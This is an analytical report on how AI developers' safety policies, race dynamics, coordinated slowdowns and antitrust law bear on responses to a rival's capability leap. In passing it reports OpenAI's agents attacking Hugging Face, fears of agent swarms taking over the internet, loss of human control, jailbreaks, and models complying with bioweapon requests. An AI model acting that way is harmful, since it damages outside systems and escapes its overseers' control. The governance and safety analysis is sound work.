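The last column shows why these policies would help so little on the day a rival makes a leap. A company's written duties are mostly the same whether it is level with its rival or has just fallen six months behind. The size of the gap may change how much pressure the company's leaders feel, but the Charter is the only policy in the table that covers how to respond.

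### Who can check the triggers

Anyone with access to a rival's released model can test what it can do and how easily users can get past its refusals. The rival's other safeguards are much harder for a competitor to check, including how well it monitors its users, protects its weights and controls what staff do with unreleased models. Anthropic needs strong evidence about a rival's safeguards as a whole before its duty to match competitors applies, and OpenAI needs much of the same information to confirm that those safeguards are not comparable.

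According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI cited its pause in training as an example of a safety choice it has to make without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. Without that knowledge, a company can't rigorously confirm that a rival has fallen short of such standards.

It is even harder to establish from outside that a competitor has a highly capable model. The threshold concerns how fast a company is progressing and how much of that speed comes from AI, so the best evidence is internal. Companies can struggle to judge even their own position. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), evaluators with access to non-public data found it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 15 had already crossed the threshold, months before the company announced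 its determination. Anthropic has warned investors that it has not always recognised faster progress promptly and may fail to do so again, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

The companies also use different scales. Doubling the rate of progress can meet Anthropic's threshold, while OpenAI's measure of Critical self-improvement is about five times the 2024 pace. An OpenAI model could meet Anthropic's definition while OpenAI still rated it only High, so Anthropic could not rely solely on the rating in OpenAI's system card.

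Embedded evaluators are the outsiders best placed to make these comparisons. According to ITPro, OpenAI gives its evaluators access to checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems when their assignment calls for it. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI but can't tell either company about the other. Governments also have some of this information. But under the competitor clauses, each company decides for itself whether a trigger has been met, without giving that decision to an evaluator or a government.

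Outsiders can check whether a company followed its own procedure more easily than whether it was right about its competitors. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. That reviewer could determine whether the Board and the trust approved a risk report that depended on marginal risk. The review does not cover whether Anthropic assessed its competitors correctly.

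### Whether any company has used these clauses

No company is publicly known to have invoked any of these clauses. The evidence of non-use is strongest for OpenAI's adjustment clause, because OpenAI must publicly acknowledge using it and has not done so. When OpenAI rated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, it justified the release by arguing that its own safeguards were sufficient, without appealing to a rival's weaker ones.

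There is also no public sign that Anthropic has relied on marginal risk in a way that required the extra approval. In the automated-research section of its August *Risk Report* (2026), the company judged the catastrophic risk from its models to be low, and METR agreed. A company that considers the absolute risk low does not need to argue that other companies' models are just as dangerous.

The slowdowns of 2026 did not depend on competitor clauses either. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the company's training pauses, and its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, to needing more time to meet its own safety standards. Anthropic delayed pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks. It described the decision as independent of any safety incidents, and is not known to have made it under Appendix A.

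A company may never need to invoke a clause in its policy, because it can rewrite the policy. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can propose a change, which the Board approves after consulting the trust. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, but does not have to give advance notice. Anthropic published four revisions between April and July 2026, most of them minor, so it can change the policy within weeks. UA.News reports that the company is considering another update to preserve human control over the development of frontier models.

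Outsiders would have the most trouble telling whether Google DeepMind, Amazon, Microsoft or Meta had taken a rival into account. Google DeepMind's reservation does not require it to announce that it withheld a safety measure because others had not adopted it. At the other three, the only sign might be a lower estimate of a new model's danger. Readers of a system card could detect the rival's influence if the company disclosed which existing tools and models it used for comparison.

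## Whether a rival's lead justifies accepting more risk

A company can rewrite its safety policy within weeks, so its response to a rival's lead will depend largely on what its leaders believe. Anthropic's leaders believe that a careful company can make the world less safe by stopping development while others continue. Critics answer that every company can make this argument about its rivals, and will make it whenever caution puts it at a disadvantage.

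### The case for carrying on

Suppose a careful company stops developing its next model because it can't yet make it safe. A few months later its rivals release equally strong models with weaker safeguards, so the public faces the danger anyway. The careful company has no frontier model to study, and other developers have less reason to copy its methods. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 policy that in such a world "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

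Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many organisations can now build powerful AI, so the danger depends on how they build it, including which safeguards they use and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. If he is right, it helps to have a careful developer among the leaders.

There is some evidence that such a developer influences the others. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first policy. But Anthropic gained that influence by making a strict promise, so this evidence only weakly supports loosening one.

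Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the February policy, defends it mainly on practical grounds. He thinks a company can't know years ahead which promises will prove wise, and that a rigid promise can have large downsides while reducing risk only a little. If Anthropic paused alone in the current political climate, he expects it would look alarmist and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire. He also argues that a company has more credibility when it proposes a general slowdown while winning. He accepts that pausing alone could be right in some future circumstances, but doubts that anyone can define them well enough in advance.

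Strict rules can also distort a company's judgement of its own models. As Williams and Freund explain, the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. The evidence is often unclear enough to allow this. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of its models' abilities in biology, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time it ended.

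Axios reports that American companies and policymakers also worry that a unilateral slowdown would give China the lead. This is a better argument against a slowdown by the whole American industry than against one by a single company, because if OpenAI paused for three months, Anthropic and Google would probably benefit most.

Anthropic's position has moved since February. In June, its co-founder Jack Clark complained of having a gas pedal but no brake, though the company did not call for an immediate unilateral pause, according to Quartz (2026). In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, saying he had become convinced that the risks required more prudence. AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reports that his plan had three steps and that Anthropic committed to taking only the first on its own, by admitting embedded evaluators.

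### The case against

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on. He thinks this made later cooperation harder among companies and between companies and governments. A promise to be careful matters most when keeping it would hurt the company. If everyone expects the company to break it then, rivals have no reason to match it, and a government would be unwise to accept it in place of a law.

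Mowshowitz does not think Anthropic should pause merely because it once said it would, and he credits the company with admitting the change early. He mainly fears that rivals' behaviour will become an excuse for going ahead with almost any model, however risky.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes at length, concedes that the company and its staff made the early commitments sound far firmer than they should have, and calls this poor judgement. He still considers the new policy better for safety. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, denies that the company made a U-turn and points to its promise to match its competitors' protection if all of them are careful. Mowshowitz answers that matching the least responsible major rival is no comfort, because the danger is no smaller when everyone is careless.

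OpenAI faced similar criticism in April 2025, when it added its clause about rivals without comparable safeguards. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quote Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, who said "the race to the bottom is speeding up". OpenAI can reply that the clause requires it to announce any change and to stay more protective than the rival. Those conditions prevent a secret race to the bottom, but they still let the least careful company determine how far the others may lower their safeguards.

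Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, are more sympathetic to Anthropic. But unlike Karnofsky, they think a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and might have pushed others to act. They also argue that if no company can slow down alone, Anthropic should press harder for regulation than it has.

OpenAI's pause in 2026 was too short to settle the disagreement. Nobody has tested a pause long enough for a rival to build a new generation of models.

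### How small risks add up

Kaplan's defence is conditional on Anthropic "not actually contributing any additional risk to the ecosystem". This marginal-risk argument can be correct if a model equally useful to criminals is already freely available. Even then, a second model adds to the danger if it is easier to use, reaches more people or corrects the first one's mistakes.

Suppose one company releases a model without safeguards, which creates a 5% risk of catastrophe, and each further unguarded model adds 1 percentage point. Four other companies are deciding whether to drop their own safeguards. The first reasons that the risk is already 5% and that it would add only 1 point, so it drops them. The second reasons the same way about a risk of 6%, as do the third and fourth as the risk rises. Each company is right about its own contribution, but together they raise the risk from 5% to 9%.

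The increase is also hard to undo. If the risk depends only on the number of unguarded models, each of the five companies, including the first to drop its safeguards, can argue that restoring them would reduce the risk by only 1 point, from 9% to 8%. No company gains much by going first, although all five together could remove the whole 9%.

When Anthropic gave up fixed thresholds, Chris Painter of METR feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm.

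A better test is to ask what would happen if every company in the same position made the same choice. In the example, each follower would have to defend an increase of 4 points. This test doesn't solve the problem of self-interest, because a company still estimates the numbers itself. Williams and Freund warn that an exception for small marginal risks tempts a company to call an increase small when it isn't. Strict thresholds tempt it to deny that a model has crossed one. Both problems come from letting the company that wants to proceed make the judgement.

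### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that later authors still build on. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI is safe; otherwise the AI causes a disaster. A safety level of 0.7 therefore means a 30% chance of disaster.

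Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues work out the *Nash equilibrium*, the set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

Take two teams, with *e* = 1 and µ = 2. The result depends on what they know:

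- **Neither team knows any capability, including its own.** With *n* teams, the equilibrium safety level is µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Here that is 2/2 = 1, so both teams choose total safety and there is no risk of disaster.
- **Each team knows only its own capability, *x*.** The safety level is *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), or *x*/2. If the rival follows this rule, a team that chooses safety level *s* wins with probability *x* − *s*. Its chance of winning safely is *s*(*x* − *s*), which is highest when *s* = *x*/2. Averaged over all possible capabilities, the risk of disaster is 1/3.
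- **Both teams know both capabilities.** The stronger team chooses a safety level equal to its lead, up to 1. At that level, its rival couldn't win even by abandoning all precautions. The average risk is 5/12, or about 42%.

A leader that knows its rival's capability can work out how much safety it can choose without falling behind. Suppose the capabilities are 1.6 and 1.2. If each team knows only its own, the stronger one chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the risk is 20%. If it learns that its lead is only 0.4, it cuts its safety level to 0.4, and the risk rises to 60%. But if the weaker team's capability is 0.5, the lead is 1.1, so a leader that knows this can choose total safety, which reduces the risk from 20% to zero.

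In this model, then, news of a rival's leap is most dangerous when it shows that the race is close. The paper's equations also give the average risk with less enmity or more teams, keeping µ at 2:

| What the teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Three teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% | 50% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 53% |

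Information doesn't always raise the average risk. If µ and *e* are both 0.5, the risk is 78% when the teams know only their own capabilities and 67% when they know everyone's.

Several of the model's assumptions fit today's AI companies badly. It assumes a single race with one winner, in which each team chooses its precautions once, but companies release new systems every few months and can change their precautions each time. It treats only the winner's AI as dangerous, which leaves out the combined risk from several companies' systems. It also assumes that any team can make its AI completely safe by going slower, but no company yet knows how to guarantee that a very powerful system is safe.

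In the model, precautions only slow a team down, but in practice carelessness can too. OpenAI stopped training runs because its agents had attacked Hugging Face. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts every firm equally. If a criminal uses a company's AI system to attack a hospital, the company may suffer little harm, so it has less reason for caution than the teams in the model.

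Companies can test a rival's released models but mostly have to guess about its unreleased ones, so they also don't fit any of the three information cases.

### What later models change

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result: the players race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. Each expects to suffer it regardless of who deploys first, so it doesn't affect their choice between racing and waiting. This is close to the marginal-risk argument, with every player making it at once.

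Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject the idea that racing is the best choice whatever a rival does. They argue that racing makes rivals more likely to race, so a company that speeds up because it expects its rival to do so may cause the rival to speed up.

The result also changes if companies can adjust their speed as they go. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other's progress while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of that research. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and a firm in the lead eventually pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible. So firms that care only about profit can sometimes restrain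 themselves without a government forcing them to.

Rival firms may not slow down until the risk of disaster is very high. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each firm's profits grow by 20% a year when both race, and that safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. Keeping pace with safety research then lowers each firm's annual profit growth by 10 percentage points. In the simplest version of the model, two evenly matched firms earn more by both racing unless racing brings about a 10% or greater chance of disaster each year. The firms count only their own lost profits, not the harm to anyone else. Governments might accept similar odds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

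In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, hidden capabilities make restraint harder because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues found that information usually increases the danger, but the teams in their model choose only once and can't react to each other. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can stop but never restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a predictable point. If detection is slow enough, or the firms trust each other too little, they may race until disaster. Faster detection can backfire when trust is moderate, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

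In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models a race among three companies that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Drawing on an earlier scenario, Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if the companies race through this period in 18 months. A shared speed limit, set to maximise their joint expected profits, would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

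One company's restraint achieves much less than the common limit, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. Stricter safety rules that don't limit speed also lose some of their effect, because companies respond by putting more computing into capability research too. Requiring every company to use 25% of its computing for safety instead of 5% lowers the risk only to about 54%. The risk is also higher with more companies, at 53% with two and 81% with four.

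These percentages illustrate a scenario and are not a forecast. Gan assumed how fast the companies would race and then chose a strength of competition that produced that speed, so the model can't show that real competition is that strong. The model does support Anthropic's claim that a company achieves little by slowing down alone. But it doesn't support going further and accepting more risk, because in Gan's baseline any company that speeds up adds to the danger for all of them.

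### When each response is defensible

The company in the lead has the best reason to hold back, since its models determine how far capabilities are ahead of safety research. If its lead is large, it also gives up little by waiting. A company that is behind has less effect on the frontier, but criminals can still misuse its model. If the model doesn't meet the company's usual safety standard, the company should hold back when the delay would last weeks. If the delay would last a year, it has to weigh the harm the model might do against the good the company could do by staying among the leaders. Someone who doesn't profit from the answer should check that comparison.

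A company can defend matching a rival's capability if its own model passes the same tests, with the same safeguards, that it would have needed without the rival. The rival's lead then affects how many people and chips the company puts into the work, but not how much danger it accepts. Loosening a particular safeguard is harder to defend. It would be justified only if the rival's model were already available, impossible to recall, and just as helpful to the same people for the same harmful task. The company would also have to account for the effect of other companies following its example.

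Cutting tests to move faster is defensible only in narrow circumstances, as another invented example shows. A careful company has a 40% chance of reaching some powerful capability first, and a careless rival has a 60% chance. The chance of disaster is 4% if the careful company wins and 10% if the rival does, so the overall risk is 7.6%. Cutting tests raises the careful company's chance of winning to 60%, but it also raises the chance of disaster if that company wins to 7%. The overall risk is then 8.2%, so rushing makes disaster more likely even though it improves the more careful company's chance of winning.

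If the company could rush while keeping its own risk at 5%, the overall risk would fall to 7.0%. But if the rival then rushed too, and its risk rose from 10% to 12%, the overall risk would be 7.8%, slightly worse than if neither had rushed. So a company that wants to cut tests needs good evidence that its rival is much more dangerous, that its own risk will hardly rise, and that the rival won't rush too. It can avoid much of this problem by adding staff and computing power to finish the same tests sooner.

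## Agreements between rivals to slow down, and competition law

A company that fears losing to a rival would find it easier to keep its tests and safeguards if the rival promised to do the same. In 2026 the heads of the largest American developers said publicly that AI should advance more carefully. They have not agreed on a pace, and US competition law may prohibit such an agreement.

### From sharing warnings to limiting speed

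The least restrictive agreement is to share information about threats, because each company still decides what to build and when to release it. If criminals find a prompt that gets past one company's refusals, that company can warn the others, which can then block the prompt before anyone tries it on their models. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, lets its members exchange such warnings.

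Rivals could also agree on common tests. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 readily complied with requests to design bioweapons. OpenAI found that Claude models were more vulnerable than its own to certain jailbreaks. Anthropic admitted that its setup might have disadvantaged OpenAI's models in tasks with external tools. Agreeing on the setup beforehand would have made the companies' scores easier to compare. A company also needs comparable scores when a rival announces a leap.

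Rivals could go further by agreeing to match safeguards. The law firm Holland & Knight describes a "capability checkpoint": once a model reached a set threshold, such as a certain success rate at exploiting software flaws, it would have to pass agreed safety checks before its developer could continue. Anthropic has promised to match its competitors' protection in some circumstances, but that promise depends on what it can find out about them. With a shared checkpoint, every member would know the standard in advance.

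The most restrictive agreements would limit progress. Companies could agree to pause when a model fails a test, or accept a standing limit on speed even when every test goes well. A standing limit might cover the computing power used for training, the kinds of training runs allowed, or the use of AI to improve AI.

### A pause triggered by a failed test

Alaga and Schuett proposed a triggered pause in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, published a related plan on July 14, 2026. He wants the United States to create a standards body for frontier AI, funded by the industry and supervised by the federal government, like FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. As Infobae's *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar* (2026) describes the plan, developers would hand over each frontier model up to 30 days before launch. The body would test it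 for cyber and biological risks, resistance to jailbreaks and signs of deception, and would renew its tests every quarter. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* reports that the body could coordinate a slowdown between the leading developers if testing uncovered major risks. Joining would be voluntary at first and later a condition of selling a model in the United States.

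Suppose three companies join such a scheme, and a test shows that one company's unreleased model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen. The body tells the other two what kind of ability has appeared, but not how to produce it. All three stop the work most likely to create or strengthen that ability. The first company builds safeguards, the body tests them, and each company resumes when its own model and safeguards pass. The two rivals don't need to rush to match the leap, because the company that made it has stopped too.

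Whether companies would join an agreement to slow down depends on its terms. If only the company whose model fails a test has to stop, every company has a reason to test less thoroughly. If everyone has to stop, a company that is behind loses little and may even welcome a rival's failure. This is why neither the developer nor its competitors should decide what counts as failing.

The companies also have to agree on what to pause. A ban on release would protect the public from misuse, but the developer could still use the model internally to build its successor. Hassabis's 30-day window has the same weakness, because it opens only shortly before launch. A pause on training would cover more of the danger but require companies to give up much more. Somebody also has to decide when the pause ends. A fixed end date might let companies resume before the safeguards work, while a pause that lasts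 until a model passes a retest could continue indefinitely if nobody finds a good safeguard, and members would be tempted to leave.

### What the companies proposed and did in 2026

On September 12 Amodei called for *pacing*, which means slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up development of the next generation of AI, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

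Amodei's plan began with embedded evaluators, the only step that Anthropic promised to take alone. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate with each other, and their governments would coordinate with authoritarian governments. He wrote that some forms of coordination between companies would need government mediation or antitrust waivers.

The other leaders supported Amodei, but in different ways. Altman agreed on the need for pacing and made the same promise about evaluators. Musk replied "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. He later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to its *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would reduce misuse but not the dangers inside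 the companies. Hassabis wrote that the details needed work but "the direction is correct", a reply that Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* gives in full. He pointed to his own plan for a standards body and did not promise to let evaluators into Google DeepMind.

Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". But on September 29 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord has four layers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*: internal controls on dangerous capabilities and alignment, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside evaluator, and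 a board committee that oversees the rest.

The accord sets no limit on the pace of development. It does not name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could run very different tests and both comply. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting and did not sign. The most useful clause for coordination may be the promise to meet regularly and set standards, because those meetings could produce the common tests it lacks. The accord also says that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*.

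In his second essay, on November 30, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), companies would have to assess risks before they start training a frontier model, use it internally or release it, and regulators could block any of the three. After a large jump in capability, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one, and the regulator could extend the wait.

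The last principle would slow frontier development more directly. A law could cap the computing power companies use to raise capabilities, or forbid them to train or deploy models above a certain capability level without adequate safeguards. Amodei prefers the second option, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait of its own. During the 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, although safety and security work can go ahead. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) notes that this is shorter than the two or three months Amodei wants the law to require.

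Suppose a developer finishes a new frontier model every 90 days and uses each one from its first day to help build the next. Waiting 14 days before using a new model this way would lengthen the cycle by at most 14 days, or about 16%. A 90-day wait could double the cycle. The real effect would be smaller in both cases, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. Even a short wait gives people some time to study a new model before it influences its successor.

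Anthropic's six-week delay in pre-training its next model probably sets the company back more. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Smaller research projects continued, which partly offsets the delay. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, will move more than 100 others, and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It has also paused general releases of new frontier models.

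OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. In it, Altman and Brockman argue for limits on how far AI may surpass people. A company would have to show that it had contained the risks of one level of capability before moving to the next. UA.News points out that OpenAI does not explain what role the government would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

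| Event in 2026 | What the leaders promised | What is legally binding | What they have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's first essay, September 12 | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Nothing | METR has a team inside Anthropic |
| Altman's reply, September 12 | Employee-like access for evaluators | Nothing beyond the later contracts with evaluators | Four organisations are at work, with narrower access |
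| Musk's reply | Nothing specific | Nothing | No slowdown reported |
| Hassabis's reply, September 13 | Nothing new from Google | Nothing | He had already published his plan |
| White House accord, September 29 | Four layers of control and regular meetings | Nothing | Anthropic and OpenAI have outside evaluators; little is public about the other signatories |
| Amodei's second essay, November 30 | A 14-day wait, and a longer training delay if needed | Nothing so far | Pre-training delayed by at least six weeks; staff moved; releases paused |
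| OpenAI's proposal, November 30 | To stop short of superintelligence rather than lose human control | Nothing | No shared limit exists |

Some of these promises could become binding without a new law. If Anthropic wrote its 14-day wait into the framework it publishes under California's SB 53, the state could seek a penalty for any breach. Amodei says Anthropic hopes to formalise its steps over time.

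Critics who want to go further disagree about how. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the principles but doubts they would be effective, because a company could satisfy a rule on risk reports without taking the exercise seriously. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed banning AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

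### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

If three steelmakers agree to produce less, steel becomes scarcer and their customers pay more. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against such deals, prohibits companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. AI companies that agreed to improve their models more slowly would also deprive customers of better models that they would have had under competition. A company that slows down alone does not break section 1, because the section covers only agreements.

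Much depends on how a court classifies the agreement. Courts treat a *naked* restriction of output, one with no purpose except to limit competition, as illegal *per se*, without considering whether it did any good. They judge restrictions that form part of a legitimate collaboration under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight doubts that any safety justification would save an agreement that a court considered naked. It contrasts a joint promise to slow development with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own schedule. The second promise is much easier to defend, but it leaves companies free to keep racing.

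Companies have some protection for more limited cooperation:

- The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives partial protection to joint research. It fits a shared safety laboratory better than a shared promise to do less research.
- In a 2014 statement, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.
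- Under the Justice Department's business review process, companies can describe a planned collaboration and ask whether the department would challenge it. A favourable answer does not stop customers from suing.

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* warns that the 2014 statement may not cover coordination on capabilities, pace or release dates. This complicates warnings about leaps, because a company that tells its rivals its unreleased model can break into hardened networks is sharing information about a threat and also revealing what its next product can do. A warning sent through a government agency or an independent evaluator could leave out the commercial details.

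Four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* on September 18, six days after Amodei's first essay. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want triple damages and a court order to stop. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. They cite Amodei's remark about needing a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, had also confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

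The suit does not claim that the safety concerns are fake. Its weakness is that the public statements contain no shared limit, schedule or date. Musk's three words are hard to read as acceptance of any particular terms. Lehane's remark is better evidence that the companies were in contact, but they could have been discussing safety standards rather than speed. Even a weak case may discourage the companies from discussing the details an effective agreement would need.

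### The case against a waiver

*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. This goes further than the narrow waiver Amodei had described for certain safety conversations. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had already questioned the companies' sincerity in asking for regulation and an exemption at once, according to *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* (Koenig, 2026). He said the combination "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the largest companies would use it to keep competitors out.

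Agreements to slow down could favor leading developers in two ways. Expensive rules on testing and security are easier for a company with billions in revenue to meet than for a new one. And if everyone has to advance at the same limited speed, the leading company stays ahead. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage, and critics object to it for that reason. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead when it made the proposal, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption from competition law a ruse.

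A capability threshold is less likely to protect the leading company than a yearly limit on improvement, provided that smaller companies can afford the required safeguards. If all companies may improve by the same amount each year, the gaps between them stay the same. If no company may pass a certain capability without proven safeguards, the leader has to wait at that level while others catch up. UA.News also cites the economist Alex Tabarrok, who argues that companies usually capture regulators slowly and behind closed doors, whereas this debate is taking place in public.

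Officials from both parties doubt that the companies need an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Miller likewise sees more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts in November how the law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose whom to ask, so their answers don't show what antitrust lawyers in general think.

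These views are reassuring about shared tests and threat warnings, but much less informative about a binding limit on the speed of AI development, which is the agreement most likely to need a statute. If Congress imposed the limit, as Amodei now proposes, the companies would not have to agree on one among themselves.

### The cryptography findings

On December 5 OpenAI and Anthropic showed how rivals can act alike without agreeing to slow down. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement, the companies say they promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods. Both are adding safeguards to their commercial and internal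 models to keep them from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The companies also plan to move their own systems to *post-quantum* cryptography in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had planned. Post-quantum cryptography rests on different mathematics and does not share the weaknesses.

The statement covers warnings and safeguards but announces no pause. It cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. Cooperation was also easy in this case because both companies had made similar findings, so neither gave up a lead by keeping quiet, and the government was involved early. If only one company had found the weaknesses, it would have had to decide whether to warn a competitor that such a discovery was possible. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek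 před zneužitím svých systémů AI* reports that AI companies also met the US government that week to discuss coordinated control of AI.

### Checking compliance, and developers outside the agreement

A company will not slow down for long if it suspects its rivals are cheating. Anthropic has cited treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model and accepted that companies would need a credible way to show they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Inspectors can count missiles, but it is hard to tell from outside a data centre whether the work inside is ordinary or a forbidden training run.

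Amodei therefore considers embedded evaluators the key to verification. They could verify a 14-day wait fairly easily by looking at the date training ended and the records of who used the model afterwards and for what. Telling safety research from capability research would be harder, since a method that makes training more reliable can serve both. To check a limit on computing power, they would need records from every data centre the company uses, including rented ones.

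Limits on capability need a shared measure. OpenAI has proposed *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that companies calculate it differently, so their figures are hard to compare. The companies would have to agree on a text and a method, and keep the text secret.

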